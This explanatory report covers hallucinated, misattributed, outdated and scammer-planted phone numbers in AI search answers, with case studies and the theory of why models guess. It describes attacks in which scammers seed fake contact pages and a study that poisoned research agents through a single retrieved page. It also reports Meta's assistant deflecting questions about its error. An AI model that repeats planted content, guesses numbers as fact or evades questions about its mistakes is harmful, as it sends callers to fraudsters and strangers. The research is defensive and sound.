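# Hallucinated contact details in AI search answers and the harm to non-expert users

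## How a phone number gets into an AI search answer

An AI search answer is a reply that a language model writes to a search query. It appears above the usual list of links or inside a chatbot. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes by predicting what comes next. People commonly use these systems to find out how to call a company. Many of the replies contain a phone number, and some of the numbers are wrong. A wrong number may be out of service, or it may belong to a stranger or to a criminal who answers in the company's name.

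A call with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person or nobody, whereas a letter with a misspelt street name will probably still arrive. The digits don't show whose number it is, so a caller can only check it against another source. Non-expert users, meaning people who don't know roughly how AI systems produce answers and where they fail, whatever their age or education, may see no reason to check.

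### What ordinary search shows

Suppose an airline has cancelled a customer's flight, and the customer searches Google for the airline's name and "phone number". An ordinary search engine keeps an index, which is a stored record of the web pages it has visited, and ranks those pages against the query. The customer gets a page of separate results, which should include a link to the airline's own contact page. The page may also include a business listing, which shows a company's name, opening hours and number from a profile the business can manage itself, and paid adverts marked as sponsored.

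Each item shows its source, so a careful customer can check whether a number is on the airline's own website, but people can still be misled. ConsumerAffairs (2026) described a traveller who searched for Lufthansa's customer service after the link in a genuine email from the airline about a flight change did not work. Scammers had bought a sponsored result that appeared above Lufthansa's own link and closely resembled it. The "agent" who took his call charged him more than $12,000 to fix the booking, and the promised refund never came.

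Some cases are less blatant. The travel blog View from the Wing, in *Google Search Is Tricking Passengers Into Using Costly Scam Agencies*, complained that Google's results for airline numbers lead to travel agencies that pose as the airline and charge for changes the airline would make for free. In its example, a 17-year-old's American Airlines flight was cancelled, and the family called a number they thought was American's and paid an extra $250 for the ticket home. A fair assessment of AI answers that give bad numbers would therefore compare them with search results, which were already unreliable for this kind of query.

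### From the query to the answer

On Google's ordinary results page, the same customer may not get an AI answer at all. According to Google's 2025 documentation, AI Overviews, the AI answers at the top of that page, appear only when its systems determine that they add something to the search results, so they often do not appear. In AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, or in a chatbot, the customer gets a written response even when an AI Overview would not have appeared.

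When there is an answer, it normally starts with retrieval, the step in which the system fetches web pages for the language model to draw on. According to Google's guide for website owners, its ordinary ranking systems pull relevant pages from its ordinary search index, so the AI answer and the list of links below it draw on the same index. The model also generates a set of related queries and runs them at the same time, a technique Google calls query fan-out. In Google's example, a person asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the system might also search for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. For the stranded customer, the extra searches might be for the airline's 24-hour helpline, its rebooking desk or its number in a particular country. Each extra search can bring in pages that the customer's original query would have missed.

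The system can use a page only if the page is in Google's index, is eligible to appear in results with a snippet of its text, and belongs to a site that is included in the AI features through Search Console, Google's control panel for site owners. If an airline hides its phone number in a part of its site that Google cannot read, the system therefore loses the best source for that number but can still use other people's pages about the airline. Google says that its AI features can show what people write about companies in blogs, videos and forum discussions, and that the answers can also draw on information from business profiles. To keep bad pages out, Google relies on ranking systems that favour quality and on separate systems that block spam. The model can use any page that gets past both, and scammers work hard to get their pages through.

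The model then generates a reply from the query and the retrieved text, a small piece at a time. If all goes well, it copies the airline's number from the airline's page. But because the model predicts likely text and phone numbers follow a familiar pattern, it can also produce a likely-looking number that isn't on any page. Google's guide says that its systems "review the specific information" in the retrieved pages before they respond, but it describes no step for calling the number or checking who owns the line. Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray*, an article about scam numbers in AI Overviews, says that Google's AI was pulling in information and not verifying it.

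Chatbots can also answer without searching the web. Any phone number they give then comes from what the model learned in training, and there may be no page to check it against.

Sometimes people search for a phone number that doesn't exist. Android Central retold a Reddit user's story about a friend in India who had a missing order from Swiggy Instamart, a grocery delivery service, and searched for its customer care number. The search returned a number, and the person who answered asked the friend to share their phone's screen and accept a request for money. The Reddit user later found out that Swiggy Instamart has no phone line and offers support only by chat. A system that looks for the best match to "customer care number" is poorly suited to reporting that none exists, because the company's own pages don't list a number but other people's pages do.

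In the final step, the customer sees a sentence or two containing the number, along with links to pages that, according to Google, support the information. Google keeps adjusting these links. In May 2026 it announced five changes to how they appear in AI Mode and AI Overviews, one of which placed suggestions at the bottom of the response, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Improves Links Within AI Mode & AI Overviews In 5 Ways* (2026). Even with these changes, the AI answer shows the number first, whereas on an ordinary results page the customer usually picks a source before reading the number. Looking at the source becomes an extra step that many callers may skip.

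Google's 2025 documentation said that AI Overviews and AI Mode may use different models and techniques, so their responses and links vary. A customer who asked both for an airline's phone number could get two different numbers and still not know which was correct.

### The products and their reach

Google's AI search products have the most users. In *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and that AI Mode, launched a year earlier, had more than 1 billion. By July, Google had combined the two into one search experience, as Pichai told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). Pichai also credits AI with making people search more. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reports that he said in October that the number of queries was growing at its fastest yearly rate in five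 years.

Gemini, Google's separate chatbot app, passed 1 billion monthly users in the third quarter of 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to Alphabet figures that Rijo (2026) collected in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. Rijo notes that since October 9 free accounts have had only Flash-Lite, the lightest of the three models they used to have, while the newer Gemini 4 Argon is for subscribers. Two people who ask the app the same question about an airline can therefore get replies from different models.

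The best-known rival is OpenAI's ChatGPT, a chatbot that can search the web. Rijo also reports estimates from the measurement firm Comscore that ChatGPT's share of the prompts Americans typed into seven AI assistants fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore did not publish its panel sizes or margins of error, so these figures are rough, but ChatGPT was still clearly ahead. Perplexity, a smaller company, makes an AI search engine that writes replies with numbered sources. Meta has built its assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, where people can ask it questions without opening a search engine.

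These monthly user counts include anyone who used a product at least once in the month, and the same person can count towards several products. They don't measure how many people were looking for a phone number. But if one in a thousand AI Overviews users got a company's phone number from an overview each month, that would be 2.5 million numbers, and even a small error rate would lead many people to call the wrong place.

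### Fake numbers before AI search

Scammers were putting fake customer service numbers in front of people searching online before language models were involved. *How Online Searches Fuel Tech Support Scams*, published by AARP, the American organisation for older people, describes a typical case. Gus Carcione, a 75-year-old from San Jose, California, saw an odd charge for Amazon Prime on his Visa account, searched Google for Amazon's phone number and rang the one he found.

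Someone answered quickly and said that removing the charge would be easy if Carcione read out his credit card number to confirm it. The scammer then asked for his Social Security number, and Carcione balked. The scammer told him instead to buy $150 of Google Play gift cards and read out the codes on the back, promising to refund both the cards and the original charge. Carcione did so, but the scammer said that the transfer had failed. When Carcione went back to the shop for more cards, a clerk warned him that this was a scam.

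AARP traced numbers like this one to adverts that scammers buy to appear at the top of the results for certain search phrases. Search companies remove the adverts, but not before some people have called. Phil Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, told AARP that people looking for customer service are in a hurry and take the first phone number they see. Another caller to AARP's fraud helpline, a 69-year-old man from Houston, wanted to book a United Airlines flight to Las Vegas. He paid for a $1,200 ticket with gift cards, then paid for a second after hearing that the first payment had failed. A caller from the Bronx said his wife had lost $4,000 to what she thought was iPhone support.

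Weiser also warned that Siri and Alexa, the voice assistants from Apple and Amazon, can read out scammers' numbers. Voice assistants are probably the closest forerunner of AI search answers, because the user hears a single number and has no list of results to compare it with.

Airline passengers were also early targets. By May 2024, the Austrian fact-checking site Mimikama had reported the case of a passenger from Plettenberg, Germany, who looked up an airline's service number on her phone. A friendly man answered and stayed on the line while he guided her through installing an app, "verifying" herself with her identity card and providing her credit card details. Her account was then charged five times. Google's AI Overviews cannot have supplied the number, because the feature did not launch in Germany until 2025.

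Scammers still use the older method of placing paid adverts in search results. *Fake Airline Ads Are Costing Travelers Money* (Bîzgă, 2026) cites a case from the British consumer group Which? in which a woman looking for Virgin Atlantic's number clicked the top search result, a paid advert, and ended up talking to a scammer. Bîzgă adds that attackers increasingly place such adverts through hijacked advertising accounts as well as fake ones.

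All of this evidence comes from individual cases, reported by people who noticed the scam and called a fraud helpline or wrote to a consumer site. Their accounts can't be used to measure how common the scam was before AI search or whether it has grown since. They do establish that the phone conversation, with its card numbers, gift cards and failed transfers, does not depend on AI, while an AI search answer changes how the caller gets the number.

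### Four kinds of wrong number

Wrong phone numbers in AI search answers have different causes, so a fix for one cause may not work for another. The airline examples in the table below are hypothetical, and the cruise example is a real case that Android Central reported.

| Kind | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | A number the model made up, which may still ring on a real person's phone | The answer gives a freephone number for the airline that appears on no web page |
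| Misattributed | A real number that the answer assigns to someone other than its owner | The answer gives the airport's lost-property desk as the airline's booking line |
| Outdated | A number that was once correct and no longer is | The answer repeats a reservations line that the airline closed two years ago |
| Planted | A scammer's number, published online under a company's name so that search systems repeat it | Alex Rivlin searched for Royal Caribbean's customer service, and the number in the AI Overview reached a scammer who took his card details |

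A hallucination is a false statement by a language model that neither its training text nor the retrieved pages support. Invented numbers fit this definition, but people tend to use the word for all of these errors. A planted number is not a hallucination, because the model copied what a scammer wrote, and an outdated number is usually an accurate copy too. A misattributed number is a hallucination if the model mixed up two numbers on a page, but not if the page itself had them wrong.

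Linking to sources may not solve the problem. An answer is grounded if its linked sources support what it says, so a grounded answer can still contain a number planted by a scammer. The customer could open the link, find the same number under the airline's name, and call the scammer with more confidence than before.

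## Numbers the AI invents or assigns to the wrong owner

Researchers often use looser definitions of hallucination, which don't require a statement to be both false and unsupported. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, treats hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and mentions a common alternative, text that isn't grounded in the training data or the prompt. Either definition alone gives odd results for phone numbers. The first would include a false number copied faithfully from a scammer's page, and the second would include a correct number that the model had guessed.

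The strict definition applies to the whole statement, not just the digits. Suppose an answer tells a passenger to call a railway on a number that belongs to a dentist. Although the number works and the dentist's website lists it, the answer is still a hallucination if no page gives that number as the railway's.

### Why phone numbers invite guessing

A language model can get many facts right without having seen them because they follow from rules, such as the sum of two numbers that never appeared together in its training text. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, contrast such facts with arbitrary ones, which nobody can work out systematically. If an arbitrary fact is missing from the training text, the model usually cannot tell whether a statement about it is true.

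Most of the digits in a phone number are arbitrary. A model easily learns the usual length, country code and area code, but nothing about a plumber's name, town or trade determines the last six or seven digits, so the model has to have seen them, preferably many times. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom make mistakes about frequently mentioned facts such as Einstein's birthday. A big airline's booking line probably belongs in that group, but a village garage's number may appear only once, in a local directory.

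Telling a model to answer only if it knows may not help. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Guessing seven missing digits of a phone number at random would succeed once in ten million tries, compared with about once in 365 for a birthday.

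### How often a model should get such facts wrong

The paper's main result on arbitrary facts links a model's error rate to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. In its simplest form, the result implies that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. A base model has learned to predict a large body of text, but its developer has not yet tuned it to be a useful assistant.

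Facts that appear only once in the training text are a clue to how many facts the model has never seen. The idea goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds in a forest, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notebook, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is roughly 20%. In the same way, if many companies' numbers appear only once in the training text, many other companies' numbers probably don't appear at all, and people will ask for those too.

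The proof by Kalai and colleagues starts from a simpler task, in which the model judges whether a given statement is valid. They show that when half the statements are valid and half are random errors, a base model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on this task. If the model has never seen a company's number, it cannot tell the right one from millions of wrong ones, so its error rate is close to one half. Doubling that gives a rate close to one, so nearly every number the model writes for such a company will be wrong.

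The full result for arbitrary facts holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, each pairing a question with a reply. The singleton rate, s, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the examples, divided by N. W is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the gap between how often the model produces the replies to which it gives a probability above 1/W and how often those replies occur in the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by simply rescaling its probabilities.

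The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Each question has one correct answer, picked at random from the possible answers and unrelated to the answers to other questions.
- There is only one way to write each answer.
- The training text contains no errors, so each reply is either the correct answer or "I don't know".
- Users ask about things in the same proportions as the training text does.

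Suppose a model learns from 100 million examples in which someone asks for a company's phone number. In 20 million of them, the company's number appears in no other example, so s is 0.20. If the model knows the prefix and has to supply seven more digits, there are 9,999,999 wrong answers for each company, and 2/W is small enough to ignore. The next term is (35 + 6 × 18.42)/10,000, or about 0.015. The error rate is therefore at least 0.185 − δ. If δ is 0.01, the model will give a wrong number in at least 17.5% of its replies.

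The bound is also close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues prove that some perfectly calibrated model keeps its error rate below about s + 13/√N, which is 20.1% in this example. But with only one million examples and the same singleton rate, the lower bound drops to about 8%, because a smaller sample gives less information about what is missing.

The 20% in this example is only an illustration, and real phone numbers don't fully fit the assumptions behind it. Training text contains old and mistyped numbers, and people write the same number in several formats. Kalai and colleagues expect both of these to raise the error rate. Many companies, though, have more than one correct number, which makes a right answer somewhat more likely. The theorem is most useful for explaining why small companies' numbers should go wrong more often than those of famous companies, but it doesn't give an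 error rate for Google or ChatGPT.

It also doesn't prove that an AI product has to give wrong numbers. A model could say "I don't know" about every company missing from its training text. In the example above, δ would then rise to about 0.2 and the lower bound would fall to zero. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They argue that finished products still guess because developers tune models to do well on tests that reward guessing. Of the ten popular tests they looked at, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

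Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of getting a phone number right. On a test that awards one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, guessing earns 0.1 points on average, and declining to answer earns zero. If the test also deducted nine points for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose eight points on average. A person trying to reach their bank would probably want wrong answers penalized this way.

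### What retrieval changes

When a search finds the company's contact page, the model only has to copy the number, and the share of numbers seen once in training no longer limits its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations. Search probably helps with phone numbers too, since the marketing agency Seer Interactive checked numbers in AI answers and found most of them on a page the answer cited.

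But retrieval sometimes fails to find a number. Kalai and colleagues note that their argument about test scores also applies to models with search, because a guess still scores better than admitting that the search found nothing. The grocery service Swiggy Instamart is an extreme case because it has no phone line. The theorem assumes that every question has a correct answer, but the only correct reply to a request for the company's number is that it doesn't have one.

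The model can also make mistakes when it copies a number from a page. A directory page may list fifty firms and their numbers, and a hospital's contact page may list a line for every ward, so the model has to match the right number to the right name. If it picks the number from the next row, it misattributes a real number even though every page it read was accurate.

### An early experiment with a chatbot

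Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, saw both kinds of error before chatbots of this sort were in wide use. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write test questions for a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind large language model, to find harmful replies before the public did. For one test, they had the first model write 100,000 different questions that a person might ask to get someone's phone number. They then searched the chatbot's replies for anything formatted like a phone number.

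The researchers found 2,790 different phone numbers across 3,206 replies. Of these, 479 also appeared in Gopher's training text. The other 2,311, or 83%, did not, so the chatbot had apparently made them up. This is the clearest count of invented numbers available, and the researchers could make it only because DeepMind could search the training text.

The 479 numbers from the training text were often no more useful to a caller. About 200 were helplines, including ones for suicide prevention, poison control and customer service. The chatbot sometimes gave a helpline correctly, especially if the number appeared more than 1,000 times in the training text. When a number appeared fewer than 100 times, the chatbot almost always gave it in the wrong context. In one reply, it gave a hospital's number as its own. Seventy-two of the numbers appeared there only once, and some of those were people's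 real mobile numbers.

A model can reproduce a number's digits correctly and still assign the number to the wrong owner. This error differs from inventing digits, and the number's real owner is more likely to notice it because the number definitely exists.

The 3% of replies with a number in the experiment doesn't measure how often customer service queries return a wrong company number, because all the questions asked for phone numbers and many asked for the chatbot's own, which it didn't have. The model also had no search and is now several generations old. The difference between common and rare numbers probably still holds, and Kalai and colleagues' theory also predicts it.

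### James Gray and the train company

Working out what went wrong is much harder with a commercial product, because outsiders can't search its training text. A number in an answer may be invented, memorised (reproduced from the training text) or retrieved from a page during the search, and the caller can't tell which by looking at it.

In June 2025 Barry Smethurst, a record shop worker in the United Kingdom, was waiting for a train that never came, so he asked Meta's AI assistant in WhatsApp for a contact number for the train company, TransPennine Express. The assistant gave him the private WhatsApp number of James Gray, a property industry executive. Gray had posted the number on his website, according to *Meta AI says man’s number is a company helpline*, which retells the Guardian's report. When Smethurst asked why it had shared the number, the assistant replied that it shouldn't have,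 then deflected further questions. Meta said that the number was publicly available and had the same first five digits as the train company's customer service number.

Meta's reply addresses the privacy concern that the assistant had drawn on WhatsApp's own user records, but the assistant's answer was still a hallucination. Gray's website gave the number as Gray's, and nobody has pointed to a page that gave it as the train company's.

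It is less clear whether the model invented the number. British phone numbers usually have eleven digits, so once the first five are fixed there are a million possible endings. A model that made up the ending could easily have produced a working number, but it would be unlikely to produce one that the owner had published, unless a large share of the numbers in that range are online. It seems more likely that the model had the start of the helpline's number, or something like it, and continued with digits it had seen on or near Gray's page. The model would then have memorised or retrieved a real number and attributed it to the wrong owner. This is uncertain because a published number is easier to trace, and a similar mistake with an unlisted one might never have made the news. Meta could settle the question from its logs and training data. The assistant's own explanations don't help, because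 a model generates them the same way it generated the number.

Meta's assistant has also handed out a journalist's number. Futurism retells how Rob Price, a Business Insider correspondent, ended up in a WhatsApp group where strangers from several countries asked him questions in Spanish. They had saved his number under the name "Meta AI", and one of them posted a screenshot of a chat with the assistant. It is unclear how his number got there. The mix-up resembles Gopher's reply with the hospital number, in that people took a real person's number for the chatbot's own.

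### Daniel Abraham and PayBox

In 2026 strangers began to message Daniel Abraham, an Israeli software engineer, for help with the payment service PayBox after Gemini linked his personal mobile number to the service. According to apd.cat's *Requests to delete AI data grow 400%*, Abraham at first took the messages for spam. He later worried what would happen if someone in his position asked the strangers for money instead of telling them they had the wrong person.

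Gemini attributed the number to the wrong owner, but the source of the digits is unknown. Gemini may have invented them and matched his phone number by chance, or found them on a page unrelated to PayBox. To find out, Google would have to check which pages the system fetched for those answers and then search the training text for his number.

The same account also describes a case in which the AI gave the right number for the right person. Meira Gilbert, a researcher at the University of Washington, found that Gemini would show the personal phone number of her colleague Yael Eiger to someone who searched for Eiger's contact details. Eiger had published the number only for a technology workshop, and she objected to Gemini's answer even though it was not a hallucination. The case also shows that an AI answer can repeat a number that has had little public exposure. The two researchers work with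 Anna-Maria Gueorguieva on how people can use chatbots to find personal information. The University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026) points to Eileen Guo's article in MIT Technology Review about their work.

### The Spanish engineer

Pérez Colomé (2026) describes a puzzling case in *El extraño caso del hombre*, an El País report also carried by Argentina's La Nación. In August, an angry woman sent a WhatsApp message to Fernando, a 39-year-old Spanish engineer who did not want his surname published. She wanted a refund for an order she had placed with an online pharmacy eight days earlier. When he explained that he was a private individual, she apologised and sent a screenshot in which Gemini Flash, one of Google's lighter models, gave his number as the pharmacy's WhatsApp contact.

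More calls and messages followed. One person wanted a used mountain bike, another asked about an order of mangoes in Toledo, and a third asked where to take a car for cleaning. Fernando counted at least eight calls and messages between August and October. Where he could confirm the source, it was mostly Gemini Flash. A Russian man looking for work as a cook messaged him after ChatGPT gave the number as a restaurant's contact.

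Elia (2026) reports in *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* that Fernando has had the number since 2021 and suspects it once belonged to a company. If so, the AI may be giving out an outdated company number. When a company closes or changes its line, its old number stays in directories, blogs and PDF files that the company doesn't control. A model may have learned the number from those pages, or a search may bring one of them up years later. Meanwhile, the phone company may give the number to a new customer. The AI then sends people to a stranger, even though it didn't invent the number.

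Outdated numbers are also hard to catch, even for a careful user. A search for the number may turn up several old pages that list it, since directories often copy from each other. The reliable check is the company's own current website, if it has one.

An old company number could explain one kind of misdirected call, but it doesn't easily explain calls meant for a pharmacy, a restaurant, a bicycle shop and a car cleaner, unless the number somehow ended up on all of their pages. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thinks it plausible that the assistants are retrieving numbers that appear next to businesses on certain pages. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Universitat Politècnica de València, suggests instead that a model may be generating the number rather than taking it from a particular business record. A model's errors aren't evenly distributed, so some made-up numbers can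 come up much more often than others.

The ChatGPT case is evidence against pure chance. Spanish mobile numbers have nine digits and start with 6 or 7, which leaves about 200 million possibilities, so two companies' models would almost never produce the same one at random. The models may have been trained on the same web pages, or both may tend to produce certain digit patterns, if Fernando's number has one. The evidence so far fits either explanation, and different calls may have had different causes. Rueda (2026), in *Cuando la IA da tu número de teléfono a desconocidos*, states as fact that the model links a number in its training data to a nearby word such as "pharmacy", but he offers no evidence that this happened to Fernando.

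### When the phone rings

Eight contacts in three months is more a nuisance than a disaster, but they were becoming more frequent, and this began to bother Fernando. He couldn't stop them because he didn't know who would ask an AI system next or about which business.

The callers lost some privacy too. One woman, thinking she was writing to a clinic, sent Fernando a long message with her name and photo, asking the price of a laser treatment for vaginal atrophy after menopause. He blocked her immediately, but someone else might have kept the message or taken advantage of it. Abraham's worry about money also applies here, because someone who receives calls meant for a payment company could pretend to be that company without having planted a number anywhere.

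Organisations can end up with far more unwanted contacts than an individual. In *ChatGPT Keeps Telling People 404 Media Can Solve Their Tech Support Problems*, Koebler (2026) complains that his newsroom is being inundated with AI-generated emails begging for help, which he blames on the big technology companies not offering customer service. The contact details here are email addresses, and 404 Media, a news site, can't restore anyone's account. The consequences could be more serious for a helpline. Perez and colleagues warned that misdirected calls add to the burden on such services and delay help for the people who need it.

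Nobody knows how many people receive these calls. Fernando and Price each found out why strangers were contacting them because one of the strangers sent a screenshot. Most people who get a wrong-number call hang up, and a caller who reaches a dead line has nobody to tell. The known cases are therefore probably a small part of the total, but they can't be used to estimate it.

Some chatbots refuse to reveal private numbers. When Gizmodo journalist Matt Novak asked several of them for his own, ChatGPT gave out his number and address. Grok, Claude and Perplexity refused even after he pleaded, though Perplexity gave him his username on the messaging app Signal. Such refusals protect a person whom the user asks for by name. They would probably have done little for Gray or Fernando, because the users in those cases had asked for a business, whose phone number is normally fine to share.

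Getting a number removed is difficult for a similar reason. Rueda advises people in Fernando's position to complain to the AI company, ask it to erase the number and, if necessary, go to Spain's data protection agency. That might work if the number is on a web page or in a record the company keeps. But if the model is inventing the number, there is no entry to delete, and the company would have to block those digits from its answers. In 2022, Perez and colleagues recommended a broader block on any generated phone number that is rare in the training data. Without retrieval, this would have protected most private individuals, but it would also have hidden the correct numbers of many small businesses.

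## Numbers planted online by scammers

Blocking numbers that appear on few pages would do little against scammers, because they publish theirs on as many pages as they can. When an AI search answer repeats a planted number, the model has usually copied it correctly from a false page.

### How a planted number reaches an answer

Scammers set up a phone line with someone to answer it, then publish the number beside a company's name, using words people type when they want customer service. They publish it on their own websites and in posts on forums, review sites and video sites, where anyone can write. They also put files on university and government websites, either by breaking in or by using upload pages that are open to the public.

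Scammers can plant a fake number by publishing it on several web pages, without breaking into the company or tampering with the AI model. Once those pages are in the search index, retrieval may fetch several of them, with or without the company's own contact page. One scammer may have written all the pages that give the fake number, so their agreement is less reliable than agreement between sources usually is.

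Marketers have used search engine optimisation for decades to push pages up the search results, and scammers have long copied them. The version aimed at AI answers is called generative engine optimisation. Its goal, according to the security company Aurascape, quoted in Gizmodo, is to be the single piece of content that the assistant presents as the answer, rather than to rank high in a list of results. In a list, users can see the real company's page next to the scammer's, but an AI answer may show only the scammer's number.

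Researchers disagree about why it helps scammers to plant numbers on university and government sites. *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs* (2025), a short report from the security firm ZeroFox, argues that a number looks credible to the model when these sites and public forums carry the same content. But in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Tingwei Zhang, a researcher at Cornell Tech, says that language models treat a random Reddit comment and an article on a government website almost the same. Both could be partly right, since a university's address may help a page rank well in the search, and the model may then give every page it receives about equal weight.

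### The pages that investigators found

Scammers are almost certainly planting numbers on a large scale. In 2025, ZeroFox's analysts searched for the contact number of a major travel brand, and one of the top results was a PDF on a University of Michigan file drive that gave a fake number. *SEO Poisoning*, Bullock's summary on the firm's blog, reports that they then found dozens of similar files on other official sites, including that of Pennsylvania's gaming control board. Copies of the same material were on Goodreads, a book review site.

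Cyjax, a British threat intelligence firm, found a different operation that October. *Engine Fault* (Woodard, 2025) reports over 154 web addresses that posed as support pages for 14 airlines, including KLM, Delta and Lufthansa. Every site gave the same phone number, so one group was probably behind them all. The sites were not set up to receive email, which suggests the scammers only wanted people to call.

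Woodard lists 14 sites, one for each airline, and says that each opened with a directory of ten further help pages. That makes 11 pages per site, which matches the figure of 154. The scammers had apparently filled in one template 14 times, so the operation was smaller than it sounds. This takes little effort and is easy to repeat with a new phone number once somebody reports the old one.

The largest count comes from "Dark Sourcery", an investigation that Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz of Vigilance Security published in September 2026. Their system for detecting planted contact details found attacks on 374 well-known brands, according to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026). The targets include airlines, the travel sites Airbnb and TripAdvisor, and the American banks Chase, Citi and Wells Fargo. Globes also reports that thousands of new malicious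 posts appear every day. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026), a Russian-language account of the same research, adds that the campaign planted email addresses and links as well as phone numbers.

Scammers have targeted all 374 brands, but AI systems do not necessarily give out a scammer's number for each one. An attack can fail because the search engine never indexes the scammer's page, the search does not retrieve it, or the model uses a better page. The rise from 14 airlines to 374 brands also does not show that the scam grew between 2025 and 2026, because Cyjax followed a single phone number, while Vigilance searched for every campaign its system could detect.

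### What the AI systems repeated

There is less evidence about the answers themselves, and most of it is examples. The best known come from Aurascape, which announced its findings in December 2025. Its researchers asked an AI assistant, which Gizmodo identifies as Perplexity, for the "official Emirates Airlines reservations number". The assistant gave them the number of a scam call centre and labelled it the official hotline. When they asked about booking a British Airways flight, it gave them the same American number as a "commonly used" reservations line. A customer would normally ask about only one airline, and so would be unlikely to notice that both had the same number.

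In Aurascape's tests, Google's AI Overviews also returned several fraudulent numbers for Emirates, along with step-by-step instructions for booking a flight. Such instructions probably make an answer more convincing, although they are no evidence of who owns the number.

In other tests, the AI systems gave the airline's correct details even though they drew on pages that contained scam numbers. Qi Deng, who led the research, regards this as a warning and says it is "only a matter of time" before more of the bad sources affect the answers. But the result could also be read as encouraging, since the systems still picked the right number. Aurascape's announcement doesn't include how often each outcome occurred, so it isn't enough to show which reading is better.

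Aurascape's belief that this was the first real-world campaign of its kind is doubtful, because ZeroFox had already published an example of Google presenting a planted number as a genuine contact. ZeroFox says it reproduced the result with other phone numbers, websites and brands, which makes a one-off glitch unlikely. Bullock says Gemini also repeated a planted number.

Cyjax's evidence linking the fake sites to AI answers is much weaker. It comes from one Reddit user, who searched for a way to contact United Airlines and complained that Google's AI returned the number Cyjax had found on the fake sites. The user called it and hung up because a person answered immediately, without a recorded menu or a queue. Woodard treats the post as apparent confirmation that the pages had influenced Google's AI. The matching number makes that plausible, but Cyjax does not report getting the same answer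 itself.

*Dial F for Fraud*, by Graphika, a company that studies online manipulation, describes an AI-generated search summary that promoted a fake support number to people who use apps to send each other money. These users are an obvious target because someone who calls about a payment expects to discuss their account.

Outsiders have had trouble repeating such results. Gizmodo ran some quick tests after Aurascape's announcement and could not get a fake number. Perplexity's reply mentioned conflicting Emirates numbers online, many belonging to third-party agencies, and recommended the airline's website. Perplexity still gave no number when the journalist pressed for one. OpenAI closed the Dark Sourcery researchers' report because it could not reproduce the findings consistently.

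A failed attempt to reproduce a result doesn't show that the original was wrong. AI answers vary from one query to the next, the pages behind them change, and a company may fix an example after the press writes about it. Gizmodo suspected that AI companies were starting to take notice. Because answers vary, a screenshot of a scam number proves only that the system gave that answer once, and a customer who asked an hour later might have got the right number.

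All of these firms also have something to sell. Aurascape makes software that monitors how a company's employees use AI, and its recommendations include such monitoring. ZeroFox offers to find and remove scam pages, and Bullock ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration. Cyjax sells intelligence about online threats, and Vigilance Security has its own products. Each firm did its own research and answered to no outside customer or public body.

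That is a reason to distrust the firms' claims about scale and urgency more than their examples. A firm that wants attention will publish its most alarming screenshots and leave out the searches that returned the right number. It has less reason to invent scam pages, since rivals could expose it. Cyjax published the phone number and all 14 site names so that others could look for them. The firms' reports are therefore good evidence that several AI products have repeated planted numbers, but they are a poor guide to how often a customer would see one.

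### A simulated attack

Researchers with no security product to sell have tested a closely related attack. In the Cornell Tech preprint *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied three open-source research agents, which are programs that run many web searches on a question and write a report with sources. They gave the agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and how to cancel a subscription.

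The researchers intercepted the search results on their way to the agent and added about 13 words to the text from a single page, usually one the public can post on, such as a Reddit thread. The added words recommended a product or business that does not exist. The researchers did this rather than post on the live web, which they considered unethical.

Depending on the agent, the altered page turned up in 57% to 76% of runs. When it did, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned the fake product. People often quote only the second range, which overstates the attack's success. For one agent, the page turned up in about 61% of runs and the product appeared in about 51% of those, so the attack worked in about 31% of all runs. Hal Triedman, one of the researchers, told Indicator, a publication about online deception, that the overall success rate was 20% to 40%.

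These percentages can't be applied to phone numbers. A question about good restaurants has many acceptable answers, so a fake one can be added to the list, but an airline has its own contact page, which should compete with the scammer's. On the other hand, Zhang and colleagues altered only one page in this version of the test, while the scammers tracked by ZeroFox and Cyjax had dozens. The experiment shows that a few false words on one page can be enough to mislead the agent, even when everything else it retrieves is genuine.

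### Whether a planted number is a hallucination

Deng insists that Aurascape's examples are "not the model hallucinating a random phone number". That is correct under the strict definition of hallucination, because the retrieved pages did support the Emirates number, as the scammers who wrote them intended. Deng argues that the assistant worked as designed but used bad information.

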